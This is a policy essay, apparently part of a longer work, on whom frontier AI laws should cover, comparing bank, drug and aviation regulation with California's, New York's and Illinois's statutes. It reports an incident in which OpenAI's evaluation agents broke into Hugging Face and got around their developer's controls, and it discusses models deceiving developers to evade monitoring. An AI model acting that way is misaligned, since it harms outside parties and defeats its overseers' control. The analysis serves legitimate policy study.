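By then, Ball had joined OpenAI, one of the companies his trigger would cover. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he was to lead a new team working on the company's frontier policy and internal governance. He started on 6 July, according to FAI's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026). The joint paper came out a year before the move, so the job can't explain its argument, but readers may want to keep the job in mind when reading what he now writes about open models.

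Regulation could favour incumbents because large firms can afford to comply and their challengers can't. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that a high threshold exempts small firms and so reduces the pressure towards concentration. This is true for start-ups, but less so for a firm that has just crossed the threshold. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 2 per cent of a $1 billion research budget and 0.2 per cent of a $10 billion one. A challenger spending $950 million would have a reason to stay below the threshold. Legislators could reduce this effect by imposing only reporting duties at the threshold and adding the expensive ones at a higher level of spending.

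Like this trigger, SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act were meant to spare small firms. The Institute for Law & AI pointed this out when it answered Ball and others in a debate about whether federal law should displace state law.

Regulatory capture is a greater danger when a regulator deals with the same few firms every year, because it depends on them for information and may come to share their views. Ball hopes that competition among private bodies will reduce this danger. Competition could also increase it if developers shop around for the most agreeable certifier, and his scheme includes safeguards against that.

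### The duties hold up better than the trigger

Most of these objections are about which companies the law covers. DeepSeek may spend too little, Moonshot may borrow someone else's research, and two companies working together may each stay below the spending threshold. None of these possibilities is a reason to ignore how a covered company protects its secrets, vets its staff or monitors its customers. The objections therefore weaken the claim about coverage more than the claim about duties.

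One weakness of the Carnegie proposal is its breadth. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), replying to a different piece by Ball, argues that debates about AI treat it as a single thing to govern when it has many layers, and raises the question of where exactly the risk lies. The same objection could be made to a duty to manage "the company's activities as a whole". That duty needs to be broken down into specific requirements that somebody can check, and some of them will still be tests of particular models.

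The spending trigger remains a sensible way to choose companies for expensive duties, because a firm that spends $1 billion a year on research can pay for auditors and a risk officer. Because spending is a poor guide to who has a dangerous model, a law could keep the trigger for those duties and add a narrower rule, based on demonstrated capability, for firms like the efficient lab. That would bring back some of the arguments about measuring models that Ball and Ramakrishnan hoped to avoid, but only for firms that the spending trigger leaves out.

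## How banking, medicines and aviation choose the unit of regulation

American law regulates banks largely as companies and medicines one product at a time, and Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI developers are more like banks. Their description of banking is broadly right. But drug regulators also inspect factories, and in aviation the designer, the manufacturer and the airline need separate approvals.

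### Entity-based and activity-based rules in finance

Financial regulators have long argued about whether to regulate entities or activities, often without defining either term. *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (Borio, Claessens and Tarashev, 2022), a paper written at the Bank for International Settlements, proposes defining both by what a rule constrains. An activity-based rule constrains one activity by itself, while an entity-based rule constrains the combination of activities inside a firm.

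A rule that limits mortgages to 80 per cent of a house's value is activity-based, because an inspector can check a loan against it without knowing anything about the lender. A capital requirement, which compares a bank's capital with all its assets, weighted by risk, is entity-based. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and a 7 per cent requirement needs $7 billion of capital. A mortgage that is harmless in that bank can be dangerous in one with almost no capital.

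Borio and colleagues recommend activity rules where a service can break down even though the firms that provide it stay healthy. Entity rules are better where a firm's failure would interrupt the service. The danger in banking comes from combining deposits that customers can withdraw at any time with loans that last for years. A regulator can also use both types of rule, for instance by combining the mortgage limit with the capital requirement.

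Borio and colleagues disagree in part with supporters of activity rules, who often say that the same service should face the same rules, whoever offers it. If the aim is to protect the financial system, a company that handles half of a country's payments should meet stricter standards than one that handles a hundredth.

Each approach also leaves a gap, which the IMF (2014) illustrates with a grid of firms and activities. Lending can move to other firms if a rule covers only banks, and banks can move into other risky business if it covers only lending. The firm that sells agents built on Pellworth's P-1, without training any models, is in much the same position as a lender that isn't a bank.

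Under these definitions, a mortgage limit that applies only to banks is still activity-based, because the label depends on what the rule regulates, not on what triggers it. The theory therefore supports the Carnegie proposal's claim about duties, since a developer's risks also come from how its activities combine. It gives much weaker support for using annual spending to choose which developers to cover.

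### Size thresholds and corporate groups

American banking law uses size to decide which firms face the strictest rules. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act imposed extra requirements on bank holding companies with more than $50 billion in assets. These included stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in an imagined recession, and plans for winding the company up if it failed. The Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks* describes how a 2018 law exempted companies with between $50 billion and $100 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide which requirements to apply to those with between $100 billion and $250 billion.

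A bank holding company is a company that controls a bank. A company has control if it owns at least a quarter of the bank's voting shares or can elect most of its directors. The Fed supervises the group as a whole and adds up its assets, so the group can't evade rules by splitting its assets among several companies.

Large technology companies that offer financial services present a different problem, because most of their business is outside finance. Borio and colleagues suggest that these companies put their financial business in a separate subsidiary. Regulators could then supervise the subsidiary closely and make sure it could survive trouble at the parent. A conglomerate could likewise put its frontier AI research in a subsidiary, though this would work less well if products throughout the group ran on the subsidiary's models.

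Group supervision can also depend too much on legal form. Signature Bank, which failed in March 2023, had no holding company, so most of the enhanced requirements did not apply to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*. An AI law that applied only to corporations with subsidiaries would have a similar gap.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the threshold

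Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), part of a group with about $212 billion in assets, served mostly technology and life sciences companies. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* reports that about 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured. Customers therefore had a strong reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March, when California's regulator closed the bank.

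The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its 2023 review lists four causes of the bank's failure. The bank's directors and managers failed to manage its risks. The Fed's supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable it was, and when they found problems, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. Finally, a shift in the Fed's policy and the changes that followed the 2018 law had weakened both the rules and the supervision.

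In July 2018 the Fed raised its own threshold for intensive supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion. It estimated that this delayed stricter supervision of SVB by at least three years. About eight people supervised the group until 2021, when a new team of 20 took over. Scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40 per cent between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank was growing rapidly.

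Silicon Valley Bank's average assets passed the $100 billion threshold in June 2021, but the rules gave it time to adjust. The Federal Reserve would not have stress-tested it until 2024. The bank therefore grew to twice the threshold and collapsed before some of the main requirements took effect.

The Federal Reserve also calculated how SVB would have done under the old rules. One of them, the liquidity coverage ratio, requires a bank's cash and easily sold assets to equal at least 100 per cent of the money likely to flow out during 30 days of stress. SVB's ratio would have been about 91 per cent in December 2022, a shortfall of $8 billion, and about 83 per cent in February 2023, a shortfall of $14 billion.

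Under the old rules, the full ratio applied to banks with at least $250 billion in assets or at least $10 billion in foreign exposure. SVB would have been covered only because of its foreign exposure. A second threshold can thus cover a firm that the first one misses, although the Fed concedes that SVB might have limited its foreign business to avoid the rule.

The old requirements alone probably would not have saved the bank. An extra $14 billion is small beside the $140 billion that customers withdrew or were about to withdraw. The old capital rules would have counted more of SVB's losses, but its main capital ratio would have fallen only from 12.1 to 10.4 per cent, still well above the required 7 per cent. The Fed argues that SVB would also have had to publish its liquidity ratio every quarter and might have run itself differently under closer scrutiny, which is plausible but impossible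 to test.

### What the supervisors did

SVB was above the new threshold for almost two years before it failed, so the threshold can't explain everything that went wrong. The threshold still mattered after SVB crossed it, because the new supervisory team inherited satisfactory ratings from the old one and found it awkward to downgrade the bank so soon.

From July 2022, SVB repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive a loss of funding. Its managers switched to less conservative assumptions, which hid some of the risk. Supervisors described the shortfall as "operational" and continued to rate the bank's liquidity as satisfactory. When the bank failed, they had 31 findings open against the group, about three times as many as at similar banks. They had spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing its problems, but had not yet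 delivered it.

Later reviews put more of the blame on the supervisors. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the Fed's inspector general blamed the threshold changes only for weaker supervision during the period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. In September 2026 the Fed announced the first findings of an outside review by the consultancy Starling. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), Starling found that supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's main weaknesses by March 2022. It attributed their delay in responding partly to a longstanding fear of acting without certainty and to confusion about who could make decisions. It found that the 2018 changes had not caused the delay.

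Both the 2023 and 2026 reviews warrant caution. The Fed completed the 2023 review in less than seven weeks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023). When it announced the findings of Starling's 2026 review, it had not released the full report. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the preliminary version as an assessment of three earlier government reviews. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to Starling's connections with Randal Quarles, who led the Fed's supervision until October 2021.

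The two accounts conflict less when the periods are considered separately. The higher threshold explains why intensive supervision began late and why some requirements did not yet apply. It doesn't explain why supervisors who had the relevant information in March 2022 took no decisive action over the following year. It is still disputed whether the earlier policy had also made them more timid. Staff told the Fed's 2023 reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting.

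The number of findings against Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was a poor measure of whether supervision was working. The Ritz Herald's *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons* reports a speech in which Michelle Bowman, now the Fed's head of supervision, counted 54 findings against SVB since 2019 and said that none addressed its core interest-rate and liquidity risks. The Fed's 2023 review lists six findings on liquidity management and one on interest-rate modelling, so she presumably distinguishes the bank's procedures from its actual exposure. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by filing dozens of complaints about Pellworth's risk documents without noticing that its research server is open to the internet.

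### Keeping a threshold current and a regulator staffed

A fixed threshold can also become too low. Bowman (2026) told senators in February that inflation and economic growth had brought small banks under rules meant for much larger ones. The banking sector's assets grew by 37 per cent between 2016 and 2022. If the $50 billion threshold had grown at the same rate, it would have reached about $69 billion, and SVB would still have crossed it before reaching the $100 billion one.

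A $1 billion spending threshold for AI developers could go out of date faster. If spending across the industry doubled every year, a firm that spent $125 million when the law passed would reach the threshold three years later without moving any closer to the frontier. Legislators could tie the threshold to leading firms' budgets. They would also need to keep transition periods short, because a two-year grace period would cancel the advantage of the Carnegie clause about planned spending.

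Company supervision also requires people who understand the company. The Fed's supervisory staff shrank by 3 per cent while bank assets grew by 37 per cent. At the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervised Signature, 40 per cent of the examiner positions for large institutions had been vacant or filled by temporary staff since 2020, according to San Jose Inside's *Fed Slams Its Own Oversight of Silicon Valley Bank*. The agency blamed New York's cost of living and competition from better-paying employers. An AI regulator, including one that issued bank-style charters to developers, would compete for staff with the companies it supervised.

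Bank examiners have a legal right to see confidential records, which outside AI evaluators generally lack. METR examined Anthropic's unpublished data because Anthropic agreed. But the SVB case shows that access is not enough if the people who see a problem don't know whether they have the authority to act.

### Medicines: the drug and the factory

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves each drug for specific uses, based largely on clinical trials. A company with ten approved drugs still needs approval for the eleventh. This is regulation by product, but the application must also explain where and how the company will make the drug. The FDA can inspect the factory before it decides, and it continues to inspect factories after approval. Under American law, a drug counts as "adulterated" if the methods used to make it fall below good manufacturing practice, even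 when nobody has found anything wrong with the drug itself.

The 2008 heparin scandal shows why the factory matters. Patients in several countries had severe reactions to contaminated batches of heparin, a blood thinner, and some died. The FDA had allowed a Chinese plant to supply the active ingredient without an inspection, because staff had confused the plant with another with a similar name. Doctors had used heparin safely for decades, and no new trial of the drug would have revealed the problem.

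Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a medicine already on the market rarely becomes riskier because of something its maker does. This is true of a packet on a pharmacy shelf, but the maker can still make the next batch riskier. The contrast they draw with banks is therefore one of degree, since drug and bank regulators both have to watch what a firm does after approval.

Drug regulation also offers a way to handle changes to an approved product. A manufacturer needs the FDA's approval before it makes a major change to its process, notifies the agency of a moderate change, and lists minor ones in an annual report. The FDA doesn't have to decide each time whether the result is a new drug. An AI law could treat changes to P-1 similarly, requiring prior review for a new round of large-scale training and a line in a yearly report for a small correction. What counts as "major" would be as open to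 argument as it is in the Carnegie disclosure scheme.

### Aviation: separate approvals for separate risks

Before an airliner can carry passengers in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must issue several approvals, each covering a different source of risk.

| Approval | What the FAA examines | Nearest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The design of the aircraft | A safety assessment of P-1 |
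| Production certificate | The manufacturer's ability to build aircraft that match the design | A review of how Pellworth secures and deploys its models |
| Airworthiness certificate | One particular aircraft | A check on one deployed system |
| Air carrier certificate | The airline's staff, maintenance and procedures | Approval of a firm that runs agents built on P-1 |

Boeing's 737 MAX has had serious failures in both design and manufacturing. A design fault led to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Flight-control software acted on faulty readings from a single sensor and pushed the aircraft's nose down. In January 2024, a panel came off another 737 MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not put back the bolts that held it in place. The approved design included the bolts, so a better design review would not have prevented the accident. The FAA responded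 by limiting how many of the aircraft Boeing could build each month.

Airlines are a third source of risk. In 1996 a fire brought down an aircraft flown by the American airline ValuJet. A maintenance contractor had wrongly prepared oxygen generators that were carried in the hold. ValuJet stopped flying for several months under an agreement with the FAA, while other airlines continued to fly the same type of aircraft. The FAA also certifies repair firms, which gives it direct authority over contractors like the one involved. An AI law that covered only developers would give a regulator no direct authority over a testing firm like Irregular.

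Even when a product needs several approvals, regulators must still decide when a changed version counts as a new product. The FAA approved the 737 MAX as an amendment to a certificate it had first issued in 1967, so Boeing did not have to meet every current standard for the parts of the design it had not changed. The EU's rule that further development by the original provider never creates a new model could have a similar effect if regulators relied too heavily on earlier assessments.

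### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The production certificate has only a loose counterpart in AI. Two aircraft built to the same design can differ because a worker left out a bolt, whereas every copy of P-1's weights is identical. The copies can still run under different conditions, as when Anthropic's biological weapons filters covered its public products but not its contractors.

Aviation and drug regulators also know more about what they are approving than an AI regulator would. A drug has stated uses, and an airliner has limits on its speed, weight and altitude. P-1 has no comparable list of uses or limits, and its customers can add tools that Pellworth never tested. Those regulators can also learn from trials and a long record of accidents, but a law aimed at catastrophic AI risks has to work before such a record exists.

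Banking regulators have a different advantage because capital protects a bank against losses from many causes. They can require more of it without knowing whether the next problem will be bad mortgages or rising interest rates. AI developers have no equivalent reserve. Pellworth could set aside $10 billion to compensate victims, but the money would not make a stolen model less dangerous.

Governments can also step in when a bank fails. Two days after regulators closed SVB, federal agencies announced that they would protect all its depositors, including the uninsured ones. No agency could offer similar protection after a thief had copied P-1's weights. Bank supervision makes failures both less frequent and more manageable, but for some AI risks it would only be possible to make failures less frequent.

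## The enacted state laws: California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier AI law, and all three determine coverage in the same way. A developer is covered if it trains a large enough model, but most of the duties apply only if it also has enough revenue. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027, although Illinois delays its most demanding duties until 2028.

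### From frontier model to large frontier developer

The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), builds its trigger from three definitions:

- A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations.
- A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has begun to.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

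The count of operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) or other material modification. A model can therefore become a frontier model after its release. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning a year later, the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

SB 53 lists operations that a developer must count, but doesn't state that the list is complete. Pellworth's second model, P-2, exceeds the threshold only if its synthetic data or its abandoned run counts, so its status under SB 53 is unclear.

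A firm that modifies someone else's model probably stays outside SB 53 unless it uses more than 10^26 operations itself, because the law's definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". The wording isn't entirely clear, though, about whether the original developer's training run counts towards the modifying firm's total. SB 1047 would have covered much smaller modifications.

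Pellworth became a frontier developer as soon as it started training P-1, because it intended to exceed the threshold. It remains one even in years when it trains nothing, because the definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model and sets no expiry date.

Revenue, by contrast, is reassessed each year. A developer whose revenue jumps from $200 million to $2 billion during 2027 becomes a large frontier developer only on 1 January 2028. One whose revenue falls to $450 million drops out of the category the following January, even if its models and staff haven't changed. The revenue of affiliates also counts, meaning companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or have the same controlling owner. A start-up with no sales is therefore "large" if a group with $40 billion in revenue controls it, but a minority investor's revenue doesn't count.

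According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators added the revenue test to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. They first set it at $100 million. They then raised it to $500 million, according to a later analysis from the California Legislature, and dropped a provision that would have required independent audits starting in 2030. The Assembly attributes this narrowing to the concerns of the bill's opponents.

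### What SB 53 requires

| Duty | Who owes it | Object | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large frontier developers | The company's handling of risks from its frontier models | Continuous, with a yearly review |
| Publish basic facts about a model | All frontier developers | One model | By the release of a new or substantially modified model |
| Add summaries of risk assessments | Large frontier developers | One model | The same |
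| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | The company's use of its own models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | An event involving one or more models | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Do not retaliate against safety staff who report dangers | All frontier developers | The company | Continuous |
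| Run an anonymous reporting channel | Large frontier developers | The company | Continuous, with monthly updates to the person who reported |

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects. Some concern its models, such as capability thresholds and the safeguards that follow from them. Others concern the company itself, including its internal governance, its response to incidents and its protection of unreleased weights against outsiders and insiders. The company must also describe how it reviews its assessments before it releases a model or uses one "extensively internally", a phrase SB 53 doesn't define.

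Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty. This makes promises that companies used to make voluntarily legally enforceable, but companies still largely decide what to promise. Pellworth can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Unlike a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice, it does not have to show a regulator that the change is justified.

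A smaller developer has to disclose little in the report it publishes at release. The report covers such things as the model's languages, intended uses and release date, and need not mention weapons. The developer must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to publish an assessment of that risk.

Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The risk can arise from how a company develops, stores or uses a model, as well as from its release.

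The new whistleblower protections extend beyond frontier models. They cover a frontier developer's employees who report a catastrophic risk from any general-purpose model, so someone at Pellworth who reported such a risk from the small model distilled from P-1 would be protected. But they apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across the same problem by chance would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

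SB 53's penalties are modest and apply only to large frontier developers. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed up to $14 million for a first violation involving P-1. A smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident would break the law but face no civil penalty. Its employees could still sue over retaliation.

### Which incidents count

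A developer has to report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

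A theft of P-1's weights would not have to be reported unless it led to injury or catastrophe, and by then a report would be of limited use.

SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the breach probably did not meet this definition. The published investigations describe stolen code and compromised servers, not injuries or damage on a catastrophic scale, so only the last category seems relevant. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but OpenAI could dispute whether they did so by deceiving the company, or whether the behaviour demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents were also being evaluated, although the evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, not deception.

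OpenAI disclosed the breach anyway. Another company could have made a reasonable legal argument for keeping quiet. Failing to follow its own framework would be a separate violation, but someone outside the company would first have to learn of it.

### What New York removed

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December and signed amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. She had objected that the original bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

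The amendments, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the original article and replaced it with one that closely follows SB 53. The original definitions and penalties in the table come from two law firms, Hunton (*New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*) and Willkie (2025).

| | As passed in June 2025 | After the March 2026 amendments |
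|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or a model distilled from one at a cost above $5 million | More than 10^26 operations |
| Company with the main duties | One that has trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models | A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million |
| Incidents to report | Critical harm, or an event that gives demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of it | The four categories in SB 53 |
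| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

The original law could cover only some distilled models. At Heim and Koessler's price, training P-1's student would cost about $1 million, so the law would not have covered the student unless the cost of generating its training data also counted.

The distillation clause also had little effect on outside firms. A firm that spent $10 million distilling P-1 would have made a frontier model, but it wouldn't have been a large developer unless it had spent over $100 million in total on such models. The clause mainly extended the law to smaller models from companies it already covered. Without it, Pellworth can sell a powerful distilled version of P-1 in New York without publishing a report on it.

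The change to the company test may matter more. The original test counted spending on computing, which made it similar to the Carnegie trigger. A start-up that had spent $200 million training one model would have faced all the main duties before it sold anything. Under the revenue test, it is subject only to the lighter ones.

The Hugging Face breach would have fit the original definition of an incident more easily than the amended one, since an attack by 700 agents on an outside company is arguably evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The amended act keeps a 72-hour deadline, compared with California's 15 days, but applies it to a narrower set of events.

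An earlier print of the bill from the New York State Senate had some stricter provisions. It prohibited deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it counted the developer's own use as deployment, except for purposes such as training and evaluation. Developers would have had to explain how their tests accounted for a model running with more computing power or in combination with other software, which would have brought scaffolds into the assessment. The amended act contains none of these provisions. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law also lacks the independent audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

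Unlike California's law, New York's creates a new office to administer it. The office will sit in the Department of Financial Services, and large frontier developers will pay for it. These developers also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of who owns the company. A private company must list everyone with a stake of at least 5 per cent. This duty applies to the company and does not depend on any model's capabilities, but the penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day, plus any fees owed.

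The office can also make rules, including new reporting requirements. For example, it could require more information after an incident without waiting for the legislature. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports but has no comparable power to expand them.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois's SB 315 passed the state senate by 52 votes to 5 and the house by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and became law in July 2026. It uses California's definitions and most of its duties, but New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the yearly independent audit as the law's most significant difference from the other two.

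The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit covers compliance with the section on frameworks, release reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the auditor would examine it only as far as the company's framework deals with it. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the act's obligations.

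The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and recommend improvements. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority.

The audit therefore examines the company, although much of the evidence will concern models. Suppose Pellworth's framework requires it to test every model for hacking ability and to get its risk officer's approval before engineers use the model. The auditor would ask for P-1's test records and the signed approval. If the officer had signed three weeks after the engineers started using P-1, the auditor would report a deviation. The auditor would not have to repeat the hacking test or decide whether P-1 is safe.

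Illinois requires a procedural check like the one Anthropic already commissions each year, not a judgement of the risk itself like METR's. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass the check by following that framework faithfully.

The law firm Akerman argues that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks. Staff in California can report violations, but someone must notice a problem and be willing to speak. Illinois requires an annual audit and gives the auditor a right to all reasonably necessary materials, unredacted.

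The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do with financial audits. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer can insist that auditors work on its premises and can restrict their note-taking, which protects secrets but may slow a difficult audit. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can also remove trade secrets from the copy it shows the state on request, so the auditor may be the only outsider who sees the full findings.

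Like the Illinois law, California's SB 53 requires an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates to staff and quarterly summaries for directors. Accounts of the Illinois law sometimes overstate how far it goes beyond California's. Davis Wright Tremaine, for example, lists these three requirements among the ways Illinois goes further.

### Four firms under three laws

Suppose four companies do business in all three states in 2028, when every duty is in force. Pellworth has trained P-1 with 2 × 10^26 operations and had revenue of $4 billion in 2027. A start-up has spent $200 million on rented computing to train one model with roughly 2.9 × 10^26 operations, and has almost no sales. A conglomerate has revenue of $40 billion, but its best model took 9 × 10^25 operations. An integrator earns $800 million a year from agents that run on other companies' models, and has trained no models itself.

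| Duty | Pellworth | Start-up | Conglomerate | Integrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | All three states | None | None | None |
| Publish basic facts at release | All three | All three | None | None |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments at release | All three | None | None | None |
| Send summaries of risk from internal use | All three | None | None | None |
| Report critical safety incidents | All three | All three | None | None |
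| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All three | All three | None | None |
| Do not retaliate against staff who report violations | California and Illinois | California and Illinois | None | None |
| Run an anonymous reporting channel | California and Illinois | None | None | None |
| File a disclosure statement and pay towards oversight | New York and Illinois | None | None | None |
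| Commission a yearly audit | Illinois | None | None | None |

"None" refers only to these three laws. All four companies remain subject to ordinary rules on fraud, employment and so on.

The start-up's model may be more capable than P-1, since it took more computing to train. If the start-up never releases it, the start-up doesn't even have to provide the report on basic facts. A laboratory could raise $3 billion from investors, train a very large model and use it only for its own research, without having to provide a framework or a summary of the risks from internal use. It would have to report critical safety incidents and leave its safety staff free to speak, but a state would learn little about it in an ordinary year.

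The conglomerate has used 9 × 10^25 operations, which is 10^25 short of the threshold. One more round of reinforcement learning could put it over the threshold, and it would then owe Pellworth's duties almost immediately because it already meets the revenue test. It has an obvious reason to stop where it is, and it might get similar results without further training by using more inference or combining smaller models.

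The integrator's position is the most stable of the four, because growth alone never brings it under the laws. Its agents may use P-1, which Pellworth's framework covers, but the laws do not require Pellworth to audit the integrator or vet its staff.

### SB 53 since January 2026

The compliance documents that OpenAI and Anthropic have published are the most visible result of SB 53 so far. The public can read what the companies have promised, but it is harder to establish whether they have kept those promises, because SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and staff reports from the state's public records law.

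The first official figures are due from 1 January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services will start publishing yearly reports on the incidents it has reviewed and the Attorney General will start doing the same for reports from staff. Both must combine and anonymise the information. With so few large frontier developers, this protects the companies' identities, but it may also prevent readers from telling whether five incidents came from five companies or one.

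In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a long study of SB 53's implementation. The study describes the law as a way to produce evidence, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose their reasoning, and public bodies check their claims. It describes implementation as still near its start, with basic choices to make about which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident information.

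They also want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, which is a real concern because the definition is so narrow. Another of their priorities is AI that fully automates AI research, which SB 53 addresses only indirectly. Anthropic concluded in November that it had crossed its own threshold for automated research, but faster research is not one of the three model behaviors that can create a catastrophic risk under SB 53. A company would have to connect it to one of those behaviors, such as evading control.

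Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another is at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the study, is at OpenAI. These moves don't discredit their advice, and they probably reflect how few people have the relevant expertise.

California's Department of Technology must review all three definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Training compute and revenue meet these criteria better than a test of dangerous capabilities would. But the department must also keep the definition of a frontier model focused on the frontier. If Epoch AI's projection is right, so many models will exceed 10^26 operations by the first deadline that the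 threshold may already need revising.

The department can only make recommendations. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law would cover, but legislators removed that power, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Every change to the threshold therefore needs a new statute. Congress could intervene first by passing a federal draft, described in Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), that would override all three state laws for three years.

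### How far these laws regulate the company

For a firm like Pellworth, these are already company-level laws in most respects. Its framework must address the risk that an insider steals its weights. If it abolishes a safety committee that its framework relies on, it probably has to publish and explain the change. If its engineers use an unreleased model extensively, the framework must cover the risk, and the state should receive a summary of any assessment. Ball and Ramakrishnan raised all three problems as reasons to look beyond individual models.

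SB 53 still leaves out some of the risks on their list. It requires the framework to cover the security of unreleased weights but doesn't mention the theft of training methods. It also places no duties on outside testers. Giving a model to a firm like Irregular for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so it doesn't require a release report.

The duties' bigger weakness is that they set few minimum standards. None of the three laws prohibits the release of a dangerous model in the way SB 1047 would have. They require Pellworth to have a policy on insiders but don't specify how good it must be, so an Illinois auditor will be able to hold Pellworth only to its own written policy. Setting few standards may be sensible while experts disagree about what works, and New York's power to make rules leaves some room to demand more information later.

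The gaps in coverage come from requiring both a large model and high revenue. Dropping the model test would bring in companies that only dabble in AI. Counting AI research spending, as the Carnegie proposal does, would cover the conglomerate if it spent enough, but not the start-up or the integrator. New York's original test, based on total spending on frontier models, would cover only the start-up of the three.

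## The federal proposals of 2026

Congress had passed no frontier AI law by 4 December 2026, but members had proposed three detailed bills or drafts, and the leading developers and the White House had their own plans. Two of the proposals use a company's AI spending as one test of whether it is covered, so they could include well-funded firms whose sales are too low for the main duties of the state laws. Most of the proposals would also let someone outside the company stop a dangerous model, a decision that California, New York and Illinois leave to the developer.

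### From one large draft to the FRONTIER Act

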